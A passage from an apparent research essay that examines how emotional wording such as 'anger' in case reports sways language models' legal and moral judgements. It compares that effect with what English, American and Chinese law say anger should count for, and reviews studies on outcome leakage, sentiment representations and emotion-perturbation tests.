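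Anger alone never satisfies this test. The defence fails if the killer acted in "a considered desire for revenge", and killers cannot rely on a provocation that they incited to give themselves an excuse for violence. Sexual infidelity does not count as a trigger, although the Court of Appeal held in *R v Clinton* (2012) that juries may consider it as context for another trigger. The loss of control need not be sudden. Once there is enough evidence for a jury to consider the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

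So reports of different offences can use the same emotional words. A mother who loses self-control and kills a man because she fears he is about to stab her child may be guilty only of manslaughter. A man who broods over an insult for a week and then kills in a fury is guilty of murder. A report of either killing could mention "rage" and a lost temper, but only the mother had a qualifying trigger.

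American law has two main versions of the rule. Under the federal homicide statute and the law of many states, a killing "upon a sudden quarrel or heat of passion" is voluntary manslaughter. Courts traditionally require a provocation that would inflame a reasonable person and too little time to cool off. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft code that states can adopt, a killing is manslaughter if the killer acted under an extreme mental or emotional disturbance with a reasonable explanation or excuse. The Code requires no sudden provocation, and the jury considers the explanation from the viewpoint of a person in the killer's situation. New York adopted a version of this rule but requires the defendant to prove the disturbance.

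Anger can also be evidence against premeditation, which first-degree murder requires in much of the United States. The audit includes a report of a killing with a kitchen knife, for which SaulLM's answer was "first-degree murder". "Viciously" added 0.22 to the score and "unleashing" added 0.17, but "rushed" and "anger" together subtracted 0.18. The audit counts all of these effects as unreliable. Yet a hurried attack in anger is some evidence that the killer did not plan it, so an American lawyer would expect "rushed" and "anger" to lower the score. We don't know whether SaulLM had learned this rule or something unrelated. The report describes no provocation, so the anger would not justify a manslaughter verdict.

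### Venting anger as part of an offence in China

China's offence of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" covers several kinds of disorder, including beating people "at will" in grave circumstances, and usually carries a maximum sentence of five years. A 2013 judicial interpretation by China's top court and top prosecution office applies the offence to people who make trouble without cause to seek thrills, vent their emotions or show off their strength. Motive therefore helps define this offence, unlike most others.

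The interpretation also covers people who use a chance dispute as a pretext, unless the victim deliberately caused the dispute or was mainly responsible for its escalation. It generally excludes violence that arises from family, neighbour or debt disputes. Lawyers had connected the offence with emotion before 2013. Wang, a law student writing in 2011, describes a school of thought that considers a beating to be "at will" if the attacker had a motive such as venting dissatisfaction or hitting people for fun. On this view, an attacker with such a motive is guilty even if he says something set him off.

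Motive can determine whether an act is a crime at all. Zou (2023), in *轻微暴力行为入刑否定论*, explains that a beating in China is the crime of intentional injury only if it causes at least a "minor injury", a forensic grade that can include a broken rib. Anything less, including a "slight injury", normally brings only administrative penalties. But a slight injury can still lead to a conviction for picking quarrels, for instance if the attacker used a weapon. In Germany, by contrast, any beating can be a crime.

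Three cases in Procuratorate Daily (2022), the Chinese prosecutors' newspaper, show how this works:

- **A stranger in the street.** Xia had been drinking by the roadside when he slashed a passing stranger's head with a fruit knife. He said that he thought he had heard the man swear at him. The injury was slight, so some of those discussing the case argued that he had committed no crime of intentional injury. The prosecutors chose picking quarrels, and the court sentenced him to two and a half years.
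- **A neighbour and a shared path.** Jiang was furious because a neighbour had stopped a delivery to his home. The families had been in conflict for more than 20 years. He hit the neighbour with the back of an axe and broke a bone in his forehead, a minor injury. The police treated this as intentional injury. After Jiang apologised and paid more than 30,000 yuan, the prosecutors dropped the case.
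- **A joke about a debt.** Yang was furious when another man joked about his gambling debt in front of a dozen people. They fought, and Yang cut the man's wrist with a knife. The injury was slight, but the police sent the case to prosecutors on suspicion of picking quarrels.

The newspaper uses the same Chinese word for Jiang's anger and Yang's. Jiang caused the more serious injury but avoided prosecution, partly because his anger came from a real dispute that he then helped to settle. If a model always counted the word as evidence of picking quarrels, the word would push its judgement of Jiang in the wrong direction.

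Even lawyers can disagree about whether a fight should be charged as picking quarrels or intentional injury. Xing (2022) discusses a brawl between customers and two managers of a karaoke bar, in which the arguments for each charge do not depend on how angry anyone was. One argument for picking quarrels was that the men were strangers without a grudge, their dispute over the bill had ended, and they were fighting in a public place. Xing preferred intentional injury because the managers had struck first and the customers hit back at them specifically. It was also about three in the morning, when few people were around to be alarmed.

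The boundaries of the offence of picking quarrels remain vague. Kiyoutes (2024), in *A Comparative Study of the Legal Evolution and Cognate Offenses*, criticises it for having no standard measure of seriousness and for letting courts punish dissent. In one case, prosecutors charged a young man over graffiti under a law that required at least 5,000 yuan of damage. When his lawyer disputed their estimate of 5,638 yuan, they changed the charge to picking quarrels, which required only 2,000 yuan.

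### Fear, public feeling and remorse

The victim's feelings can also be an element of an offence. Under section 4 of England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997, it is an offence to make someone fear violence on at least two occasions if the offender knows or ought to know that their conduct will have this effect. If a report describes the victim as "terrified", deleting that word could remove the evidence of the offence.

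For other offences, the test concerns how an onlooker would feel. The English offence of affray requires violence, or a threat of it, that would make a person of reasonable firmness at the scene fear for their safety. No bystander needs to have been afraid or even present. A bystander's fear may help show how threatening the violence was, but a model should not treat the absence of fear as a defence.

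Prosecutors in Taiwan made a similar argument about a late-night fight. They claimed that neighbours would have heard it and become afraid, and that this proved harm to public order. The Taiwan High Court Taichung Branch dismissed their appeal and upheld the acquittals (*112年度上訴字第3204號*). In Xia's case, however, the Chinese prosecutors sought a heavier sentence partly because a knife attack on a stranger damages the public's sense of security. This is a reason to consider how an attack affects the public, but a report writer's outraged tone does not by itself justify a heavier sentence.

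Remorse comes after the act, so it cannot change which offence the person committed, but it can affect the sentence or the decision to prosecute. Procuratorate Daily (2022) reports a quarrel over a parking space in which both men lost their tempers and Gao broke the other man's rib. Gao waited for the police, confessed and paid compensation, and the victim forgave him. The court considered his remorse along with the other facts and gave him a suspended sentence of five months. Xia's excuses and refusal to pay compensation counted against him.

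National guidance on minor-injury cases, printed in Procuratorate Daily (2023), similarly favours leniency when the violence arose from a personal dispute or a chance event, and severity when the offender showed great malice. England's sentencing guidelines for assault list remorse and significant provocation as reasons for a lower sentence. A model that predicts Gao's sentence should therefore count his remorse in his favour, but one that predicts the charge should ignore it. If Gao says "I'm sorry I pushed him", however, he also admits the push, and a charge prediction model may use that admission.

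### Anger in jurors and judges

Courts also have to guard against the emotions of jurors and judges. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) gave mock jurors a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. Jurors who saw gruesome photographs were angrier with the defendant than those who saw none, and they considered the prosecution's evidence stronger. Their anger helped to explain this difference statistically. But photographs of either kind led to more convictions, so anger was probably not the only reason for the verdicts. In another experiment, sympathy for a defendant influenced US federal judges.

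Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The drafters' notes define unfair prejudice as a tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, "commonly, though not necessarily, an emotional one". A photograph of a wound can show where the knife entered and also make jurors want to punish somebody. The judge has to consider both effects, because jurors may give a relevant photograph too much weight.

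### A standard for emotional shortcuts

Language models need a similar standard. Emotional wording is a shortcut when the model gives it a weight or direction that the governing rule does not. To apply this standard, we have to specify whose emotion the words describe and whether the model is predicting a charge or a sentence. If the emotion is neither part of the rule nor evidence for anything the rule requires, its weight should be zero. If it is evidence of intent alone, its weight should be at most log *L*. We will rarely know the exact weight a rule justifies, but we can often tell whether it should be positive, negative or zero.

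In England, Andy could face a charge of inflicting grievous bodily harm or the more serious charge of causing it with intent. Neither definition mentions anger. If the report makes clear that the punch was deliberate and unlawful, the anger words should not affect whether he committed an offence. They may slightly support the claim that he intended serious harm, though people can throw a single angry punch without intending it. Loss of control is a defence only to murder, so it is irrelevant while Bob is alive. If Bob died and the prosecution charged murder, the defence would probably still fail, because Andy started the quarrel with an insult and the report mentions neither a grave wrong against him nor a fear of serious violence.

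In China, the charge depends first on how serious Bob's injury is. If his coma counts as a serious injury, intentional injury normally carries three to ten years in prison, a higher maximum than picking quarrels usually carries. Under the 2013 interpretation, a court that finds both offences applies the one with the heavier penalty, so the charge would be intentional injury whether or not Andy was venting his anger. This agrees with the experts' label of "irrelevant". But if the injury is minor, the maximum for intentional injury is only three years, and the source of Andy's anger could decide the charge.

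The table shows what effect the anger words should have when the facts change. In both killings, Andy intends to kill Bob.

| Facts | Law | Proper effect of the anger words |
|---|---|---|
| Andy loses control after Bob does him an extremely grave wrong, and kills him | England | Can support manslaughter instead of murder |
| Andy plans his revenge for a week and kills Bob | England | No reduction to manslaughter |
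| Andy breaks Bob's rib in a long dispute between neighbours | China | No support for picking quarrels; the dispute favours leniency |
| Andy breaks a stranger's rib to vent his anger | China | Supports picking quarrels |

No fixed weight for "anger" fits all four cases. A model has to consider the word together with the cause of the anger and the offence in question, so it is sometimes legally correct for the effect of an emotional phrase to depend on the factual phrases.

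The standard also depends on what we mean by the governing rule. In 2023, a senior judge at China's top court found that local courts clearly tended to apply the offence of picking quarrels too broadly, according to Caixin's *The Charge of ‘Picking Quarrels and Provoking Trouble’ Has Been Abused* (2023). A model trained on those courts' decisions could learn to associate anger with the offence even where the 2013 interpretation excludes it. This association would help the model predict local courts' decisions, but it would be a shortcut if the model is supposed to apply the law.

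## Why models learn to use emotional wording

A model that learns from biased court decisions can pick up the bias. A model can also learn to rely on anger words even when every court in its training data ignored anger and applied the law correctly. This can happen as long as anger words are more common in reports of assault than in other reports and the model sometimes misreads the conduct.

### Why an irrelevant cue reduces the error

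Suppose that half of the training reports describe assaults and that the courts judged all of them on the conduct alone. Let *r* be 1 if the model's reading of the conduct points to assault and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that this reading is right for 90% of the reports. Let *a* be 1 if a report contains anger words. As in the earlier example, 40% of the assault reports and 20% of the others contain them. A logistic model gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

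$$\text{log-odds of assault} = b + w_r r + w_a a$$

Training adjusts *b* and the two weights to reduce the average loss. The loss for one report is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

Consider a model that ignores the anger words, so that $w_a = 0$. The best it can do is to give assault a probability of 90% when *r* is 1 and 10% when *r* is 0. For the reports with anger words, its average probability is then 61%, but 67% of these reports are assaults. The slope of the loss determines what training does about this:

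$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a} = \text{average of } (p - y)\,a$$

Here *p* is the model's probability of assault, and *y* is 1 if the report describes an assault and 0 otherwise. The slope is negative because the probabilities for reports with anger words are too low on average, so training raises $w_a$ until the average *p* for those reports matches the average *y*. The formula has no term for whether anger is a reason for the verdict. The weight stays at zero only if the model's errors on reports with anger words already average to zero.

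Setting $w_a$ to its best value, 0.981, reduces the average loss from 0.325 to 0.316. Accuracy stays at 90% because the model still answers "assault" exactly when *r* is 1. A developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice that the model had started to use the anger words.

Anger words help the model even though the courts ignored them, because they can signal that the model has misread the conduct. When the model finds no assault (*r* = 0), the report does describe one in 18% of cases with anger words and 8% of cases without them. A model that never misread the conduct would gain nothing from the words.

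If the misreadings are unrelated to the anger words, the best weight for those words is 0.981 whether the model reads the conduct correctly in 60% or 99% of the reports. As its reading improves, only the words' effect on the probabilities shrinks. At 60% accuracy, the anger words can still change the answer, as they did in the earlier example. At 99%, they raise the probability of assault only from 0.8% to 2.0% when *r* is 0.

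### Why models learn word cues early

Training eventually settles how much weight a model gives to emotional wording and to the facts of what happened, but which cue it learns first depends on how easily it can use each one. A model can detect "anger" from a single word, but to recognise an assault it has to combine who hit whom, whether the blow was deliberate and what injury it caused.

We can represent this difficulty by replacing $w_r$ with a product *uv*, where *u* stands for building the conduct feature and *v* for using it in the answer. Training changes *u* in proportion to *v* and *v* in proportion to *u*, so neither changes quickly while both are small. Suppose *u* and *v* start at 0.1 and the other weights at zero. The model then gives every report a probability of about 50%. The conduct is the better cue, and the slope of the loss is four times as large for the conduct as for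 the anger words (0.20 compared with 0.05). But *uv* initially grows at a rate of only $(u^2 + v^2) \times 0.20 = 0.004$, so the weight on the anger words grows 12.5 times as fast at first.

The product grows faster as *u* and *v* increase, and the conduct ends up with by far the larger weight. A model that stops training early may therefore depend more on the anger words than one that trains for longer. A language model that has already learned from a large amount of text doesn't start from scratch, so the easy cues for it are those it already represents clearly.

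### Emotional associations from ordinary text

A general-purpose model may judge conduct without having trained on charges. It learned to predict the next word, but its loss has the same form as that of a model trained on charges, so it learns to give weight to emotional wording if that helps to predict words such as "guilty" or "unacceptable".

Saim and Jiang suggest that emotion affects models' moral judgements because of the text they are trained on. They draw on Jonathan Haidt's theory that people judge mainly by quick emotional intuitions and then look for reasons, and on Joshua Greene's account of a tension between emotional and deliberate processes. People who judge in these ways wrote the forum posts and news stories in the training data, so a model could absorb the links between feelings and verdicts without reasoning about feelings. This hypothesis is plausible, but testing it would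 require changing the training text or at least comparing its patterns with those in the model's judgements.

Some evidence suggests that models associate feelings with words that don't express any. In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to label social media posts from two collections as positive, negative or neutral. Human annotators had marked all of these posts as neutral. GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate of the five, labelled 62.5% of the posts in one collection and 71.6% in the other as positive or negative. Smaller models trained on labelled posts from the same collection mislabelled only 27% and 21%, respectively. One remark expressed surprise that tomorrow would be Monday, and ChatGPT labelled it negative because it supposedly implied that the speaker was dreading work or school.

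The errors were more common in posts with certain kinds of words, such as those about work, money or death. Chen, Karimi and colleagues call this "polarity association bias" and report moderate to strong correlations. These correlations probably overstate how well the words predict an error on a single post. The researchers grouped the posts by how many words of a given kind they contained, and gave every post its group's error rate before calculating the correlation. This averages out most of the differences between individual posts.

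Another example describes "courageous" Americans resisting media pressure to be thin, and "positive" seems a reasonable label for it. The comparison with the smaller models is also somewhat unfair, since those models had learned where the annotators drew the line between neutral and mildly emotional. But when the researchers applied the smaller model trained on the first collection to the second, it mislabelled 57% of the neutral posts, still fewer than any of the five language models did. So some of the difference probably reflects a real tendency of the language models, at least these older ones, to find feelings in neutral text. If newer models share this tendency, deleting the word "anger" from a case report may not stop them from finding emotion in it.

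### When the writer already knows the verdict

Models could have learned to link emotion with verdicts from human writing, even though the human ratings collected by Saim and Jiang did not shift the way the models' ratings did. Writers can create this link without emotion swaying anyone's judgement. A person who has already concluded that an act was wrong will often describe it in angrier words, and a model that learns from the description can use those words to predict the conclusion.

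In law this is a form of outcome leakage, in which the wording of a case text gives away the result because the writer already knew it. If a judge who has convicted a man of fraud calls him "cunning" in the statement of facts, even a model that read the conduct perfectly would benefit from the word, because in a close case it reveals which way the court went. Such a model would gain nothing from the anger words in the logistic example.

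Watson and colleagues measured outcome leakage in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They divided 13,253 judgments into 33,158 claims, such as discrimination or unfair dismissal. They then trained models to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other outcome, such as an order to submit more evidence. The models received only a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts, usually less than a paragraph long. A language model wrote the summaries and was told to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two legal experts found wording that gave away the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. Nearly all the models trained on the claims predicted outcomes more accurately for these 289 than for the rest.

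The best model was a simple one that gave a weight to each of 5,000 trigrams, or three-word phrases. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek to pick out the trigrams that plausibly disclosed a result. It chose 200 of them, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". They then tested how much the predictions depended on these phrases, with macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
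|---|---|
| All 5,000 in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 in training, giveaway phrases masked in testing | 60.85 |
| Giveaway phrases removed before training | 61.62 |

A model given 4% of the phrases got 90% of the full score. It also did better than employment law specialists, who scored about 51 with the same short texts. Yet the full model lost only 1.42 points when the researchers masked these phrases, and retraining without them recovered more than half of that. Both results make sense if the giveaway phrases mostly repeat information in the other phrases.

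Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leakage when they can and otherwise find genuine legal signals. The second claim is less certain, because the remaining 4,800 phrases may include giveaways that DeepSeek missed. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the doctoral candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, barely better than chance.

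DeepSeek may also have included phrases that don't reveal the outcome. The audit counts "unauthorised deduction from" as leakage, and it was one of the strongest signs of a win. But an unauthorised deduction from wages is also a type of claim, and the claimant knows the type before the hearing. If such claims succeed unusually often, using the claim type to predict a win is legitimate, so some of the 56.07 may come from legitimate information. Training a model on 200 other common phrases would help show how much of the score is specific to the giveaway phrases.

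The giveaways are mostly phrases about procedure and proof, and the audit did not look for emotional wording. Only the model that used single words did no better on the leaky claims, presumably because it takes several words to say that a party "failed to" prove something. So the study is good evidence that a known result can leak into a text through its wording, but we can't use it to estimate how much a single adjective like "cunning" reveals.

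Using documents from before the decision would avoid the problem. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions got worse when models had only such documents. They point out that these documents lack the giveaways but may also lack facts that the court later relied on, and either could explain the drop.

### A system that uses sentiment on purpose

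Some developers want sentiment to influence a model's legal predictions. Liu (2025), in *Multi-Task BERT–BiLSTM–CNN–MHA Framework for Legal Sentiment Analysis and Judgment Prediction*, criticises earlier systems for neglecting sentiment and describes a system that classifies each case text as positive, neutral or negative. The system adds this result to its representation of the text and predicts the relevant law, the charge and the sentence. It learns all four tasks together, and sentiment counts for 40% of the total loss, twice as much as each of the others.

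On the larger part of CAIL2018, which has about 1.8 million cases, accuracy rose with emotion from 93% to 96% for charges, from 92% to 94% for the relevant law, and from 85% to 88% for the sentence. Liu takes these differences as confirmation that emotional factors matter in legal judgments.

The test doesn't isolate what sentiment adds. Liu does not explain how the version without emotion differs from the full system, so that version may also have had fewer layers or one fewer training task. Liu's significance tests compare the full system with four rival models, but not with the version without emotion. It is also unclear who or what assigned the sentiment labels, and by what criteria. If the labels reflect the seriousness of the crime, "negative" may be little more than a rough label for the conduct.

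The sentiment result adds no new information about a case, because the system computes it from the same text that the judgment module receives. Any improvement would have to come from the extra labels during training, the additional parts of the network or chance variation between training runs. One could separate these by training an identical system on sentiment labels shuffled among the cases. If the improvement remained, sentiment would not be the cause.

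Even a real improvement could be due to outcome leakage, since the case facts in CAIL2018 come from court documents written after the verdict. Liu's system was most accurate for life imprisonment, at 95%, which Liu attributes partly to the emotional language in such cases. Courts impose life sentences for the gravest crimes, so the conduct may be as distinctive as the language. Judges who have decided on a life sentence also have a reason to describe the crime in severe terms.

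### How models represent emotion

Liu's system has a separate component for sentiment, but ordinary language models learn to represent sentiment without one. At each layer, a model turns every token into an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers look for a sentiment direction, a weighted combination of these numbers that is high for positive text and low for negative text.

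Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found such directions in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. In their simplest method, they inserted positive and negative adjectives into the same sentence about a film and subtracted the average activations:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}$$

The sentiment score of any activation *h* is its dot product with *d*. Four other methods gave similar directions. One direction, found using only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, also gave sensible scores for ordinary web text and the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The score also depends on context. In "You never fail", the word "fail" has a negative score in the first layers and a positive one a few layers later.

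Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, trained probes on three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With the largest model, the best probes identified positive and negative film reviews with 96% accuracy and distinguished six emotions, including anger, with 87% accuracy. The first layer worked best for the six emotions, and a probe there can probably do well by detecting words such as "furious". This fits the idea that emotional wording is an easy cue for a pretrained model, because the information is available before the model has processed much of the sentence's meaning.

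A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the same Llama model to name the emotion, it was right at most 56% of the time. The probe may have done better partly because it had 6,000 labelled examples from which to learn how the annotators used each label.

Probes can learn shortcuts too. Anthropic trained one to detect what a character in a dialogue was feeling, whether or not the character showed it. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with 7% for guessing. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages contained hardly any emotion. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of the dialogues.

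A single direction captures only part of what changes when a text becomes more negative. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events in different tones and for different audiences. The average difference between the two versions pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for those used to find it. But for individual pairs, removing this direction left 83–91% of the length of the difference. Some of the remainder depended on whether the text was formal or casual, for example. Some of it probably also reflects differences in the facts stated, since the negative version of a story about a restaurant reservation mentions a confusing message and a longer wait.

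### Testing whether models use these representations

To test whether a model's representation of sentiment affects its answers, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of positive and negative film reviews and swapped only the component of the activations along the sentiment direction. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, this reversed the answer for 53.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. The 53.5% figure came from a direction that the researchers had optimised to change the model's answers, and directions found by four other methods reversed only 12–17%.

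They also removed the sentiment direction from every token in a larger Pythia model. Its accuracy on reviews it had classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the direction only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. The model had apparently stored a summary of the preceding clause at the comma, although a comma expresses no feeling. The influence of an emotional word can therefore spread to neutral parts of a text.

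Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on specific emotions in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They asked ten models which emotion a person felt in a short description of an event. When they copied middle-layer activations from one description into the model's processing of another, the model often named the first description's emotion instead. Copying from the last layers also worked, but this is less informative because the model's answer is already determined there. The middle-layer components that mattered for emotion were not critical for a grammatical task of similar form, so the effect did not come simply from disrupting the whole model.

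Emotions are harder to trace to individual neurons, the units of a network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, switched off neurons associated with six basic emotions and measured how well the model still predicted emotions. The effect depended on which layers they chose and how many neurons they switched off, and they concluded that models process emotion in a complex way across many layers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, warn that switching off neurons can have counterintuitive effects. The results are clearer for models that process speech. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, found that switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly impaired recognition of that emotion.

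All these experiments asked models to identify a sentiment or an emotion, so it isn't surprising that representations of emotion mattered. They would be a shortcut only if they also affected other kinds of answers. Anthropic tested whether they affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. For each emotion, the researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector. They then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and added a vector to the activations only where the prompt described certain activities.

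The "blissful" vector raised the Elo rating of these activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Elo ratings come from chess and combine results against many opponents into a single score. On the usual scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The prompt's wording stayed the same, so the emotion vectors caused the change.

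This experiment is the closest of these to a judgement of conduct, because the model evaluated something other than an emotion. But the model was choosing what it would prefer to do, not deciding whether Andy committed assault. The added vectors were also strong, at half the typical size of the model's activations. The words "in his anger" might activate the "angry" vector much more weakly.

Anthropic also found that these vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers if the dose was 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg. The prompts differed by only one digit, and the user expressed no fear. In Andy's case, the punch and the coma could therefore activate some of the same vectors as the anger words. The representation that lets emotional wording affect a verdict may also carry information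 about how dangerous the conduct was.

The vectors can also reflect which person has which emotion. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Claude can therefore keep Andy's anger separate from Bob's, at least in short texts. One could test whether this affects its verdicts by strengthening the "angry" vector where the plain report mentions Andy, then where it mentions Bob, and comparing the scores for assault.

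## Moral judgements when only the emotion changes

In criminal law, a statute or court ruling often determines whether anger matters. Everyday moral disputes rarely have such a rule, but researchers can still compare how a model judges the same act with and without an emotion in the description. Saim and Jiang did this with several thousand short descriptions of people's actions.

### Adding a feeling to a description

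Most of the descriptions come from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday situations and the social norms that apply to them. Saim and Jiang selected 4,678 contested situations, all from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a person bought a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter. In another, a parent cut off a teenage daughter's internet access.

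GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion for each situation. The positive emotions were compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride and relief, and the negative ones were anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse and sadness. It then added each emotion with one of four templates: "Feeling remorse, I...", "Out of remorse, I...", "In my remorse, I...", or an adverb such as "angrily". It was not allowed to explain the feeling. For example, the puppy buyer acted "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other.

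Seven models rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The instructions may have increased the effect. Each model was told to rate the versions independently, but it received all three together, had to write a sentence comparing the emotional versions with the original, and was told to consider how much acceptability changes "with emotions added". This could imply that the ratings should differ. Presenting each version in a separate conversation would avoid this.

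### Average shifts and model size

The first two columns of figures show how much each model's average rating changed on the contested situations. The last column gives results from a different test, described below.

| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Typical shift, negative emotion | Contrast flips, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 2.35 | 11% / 20% |
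| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.00 | 18% / 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 1.36 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 1.76 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 1.21 | 7% / 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 1.11 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.83 | 4% / 3% |

Qwen-3-8B's average rating of the same act differs by 2.36 points, on a scale that spans six, depending on whether the narrator feels positive or negative about it. For GPT-5.1, the difference is 0.36 points.

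Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to emotion. The averages for negative emotions don't fit this well, since GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B have smaller average shifts than GPT-5.1. But an average can be close to zero because large shifts in opposite directions cancel. The "typical shift" in the table avoids this by combining the average with the standard deviation, which measures how much the shifts vary between situations:

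$$\text{typical shift} = \sqrt{\text{average}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2}$$

Qwen-3-30B's average change of +0.15 has a standard deviation of 1.75, so its ratings often changed by one or two points. Judged by standard deviation, the two 8-billion-parameter models are the most sensitive and GPT-5.1 is the least, which fits Saim and Jiang's conclusion. Some of the variation may be noise, and repeated ratings of unchanged texts would show how much.

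Size may not be the cause, because the larger models also differ from the smaller ones in their training. Two of the seven, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, also have undisclosed sizes. GPT-5.1 wrote the emotional versions, so it was the only model that rated its own text.

Saim and Jiang repeated the test on situations where most people agree about the norm, to check whether emotion matters only in close calls. Llama 3.1 8B's shifts were larger there, at +1.18 and −0.87, while Qwen-3-8B's were smaller but still substantial, at +0.97 and −0.64. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash remained stable.

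### When an unreasonable claim overtakes a reasonable one

Contested situations have no agreed answer, so Saim and Jiang also tested the models on 1,008 labelled claims about what someone deserves, from the Justice part of the ETHICS benchmark. The claims come in groups of four that differ by only a few words. In one group, the narrator feels justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The claim is reasonable if her reason is their anniversary or her birthday, and unreasonable if her reason is that his brother has died or she cheated on him.

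All four claims in a group received the same emotion. The researchers then calculated the gap between the average ratings of the reasonable and the unreasonable claims:

$$G = \bar{s}_{\text{reasonable}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unreasonable}}$$

Suppose a model gives the reasonable claims an average rating of 5.5 and the unreasonable ones 3.0, so *G* is 2.5. With a negative emotion, the averages become 4.0 and 4.5, and *G* is −0.5. The gap has shrunk, which Saim and Jiang call a contrast collapse. Its sign has also changed, which they call a contrast flip. If the emotion had lowered all four ratings by a point, neither would have occurred, because *G* would still be 2.5.

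Contrast flips occurred in 3% to 20% of the groups, depending on the model and on whether the emotion was positive or negative. These rates are upper limits on how often emotion made a model prefer the unreasonable claims, because the published formula also counts ties and changes from the wrong order to the right one as flips.

The collapse rates are higher, at 18% to 58%, but they are weaker evidence of confusion. Each average comes from only two ratings, so a group counts as collapsed if one reasonable claim loses a single point and nothing else changes. Reasonable claims also have further to fall. Because the scale stops at 1, an unreasonable claim rated 2 can lose only one point, while a reasonable claim rated 6 can lose five. Negative emotions did lower the ratings of reasonable claims more, which could explain why Gemini 3 Flash had so many collapses but so few flips.

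Rates of 3% or 4% are also similar to those from changes unrelated to emotion. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts from five model families with and without reasoning before the answer. Turning reasoning on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a flip rate of nearly 20% is harder to dismiss because it is well above all of these.

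### Why remorse helps and relief hurts

Remorse raised the models' ratings, even though it is an unpleasant feeling. In situations with widely shared norms, it increased the average rating by 1.79 points for Qwen-3-30B and 0.76 for Llama 3.3 70B. Relief and pride often lowered ratings. For Gemini 3 Flash, relief lowered them by 0.44 points and pride by 0.38. This suggests that the models weren't simply treating pleasant feelings as good and unpleasant ones as bad.

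These exceptions make sense if the models respond to what an emotion suggests about the person. Remorse suggests that the narrator recognises they did something wrong. Saim and Jiang propose that relief suggests the narrator had expected bad consequences and so knew the act was questionable. A parent who feels relief at cutting off a daughter's internet access may also seem to be acting for their own comfort, while one who feels sad about it seems reluctant.

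Such inferences can go wrong. GPT-OSS-20B rated unreasonable claims 1.70 points higher when the narrator felt remorse. But feeling remorse about expecting dinner from a grieving boyfriend, for example, doesn't make the expectation more reasonable. The model may have judged the narrator's character instead of the claim it was asked about.

The templates make it hard to separate feelings from motives. "Feeling compassion, I..." reports a feeling, but "Out of compassion, I..." gives a reason for the act, and many people think motives matter morally. Compassion raised ratings more than any other positive emotion, by 1.91 points for Qwen-3-8B on the widely shared norms. Part of this increase may be a sensible response to a better motive, and reporting results separately for each template would help show how much.

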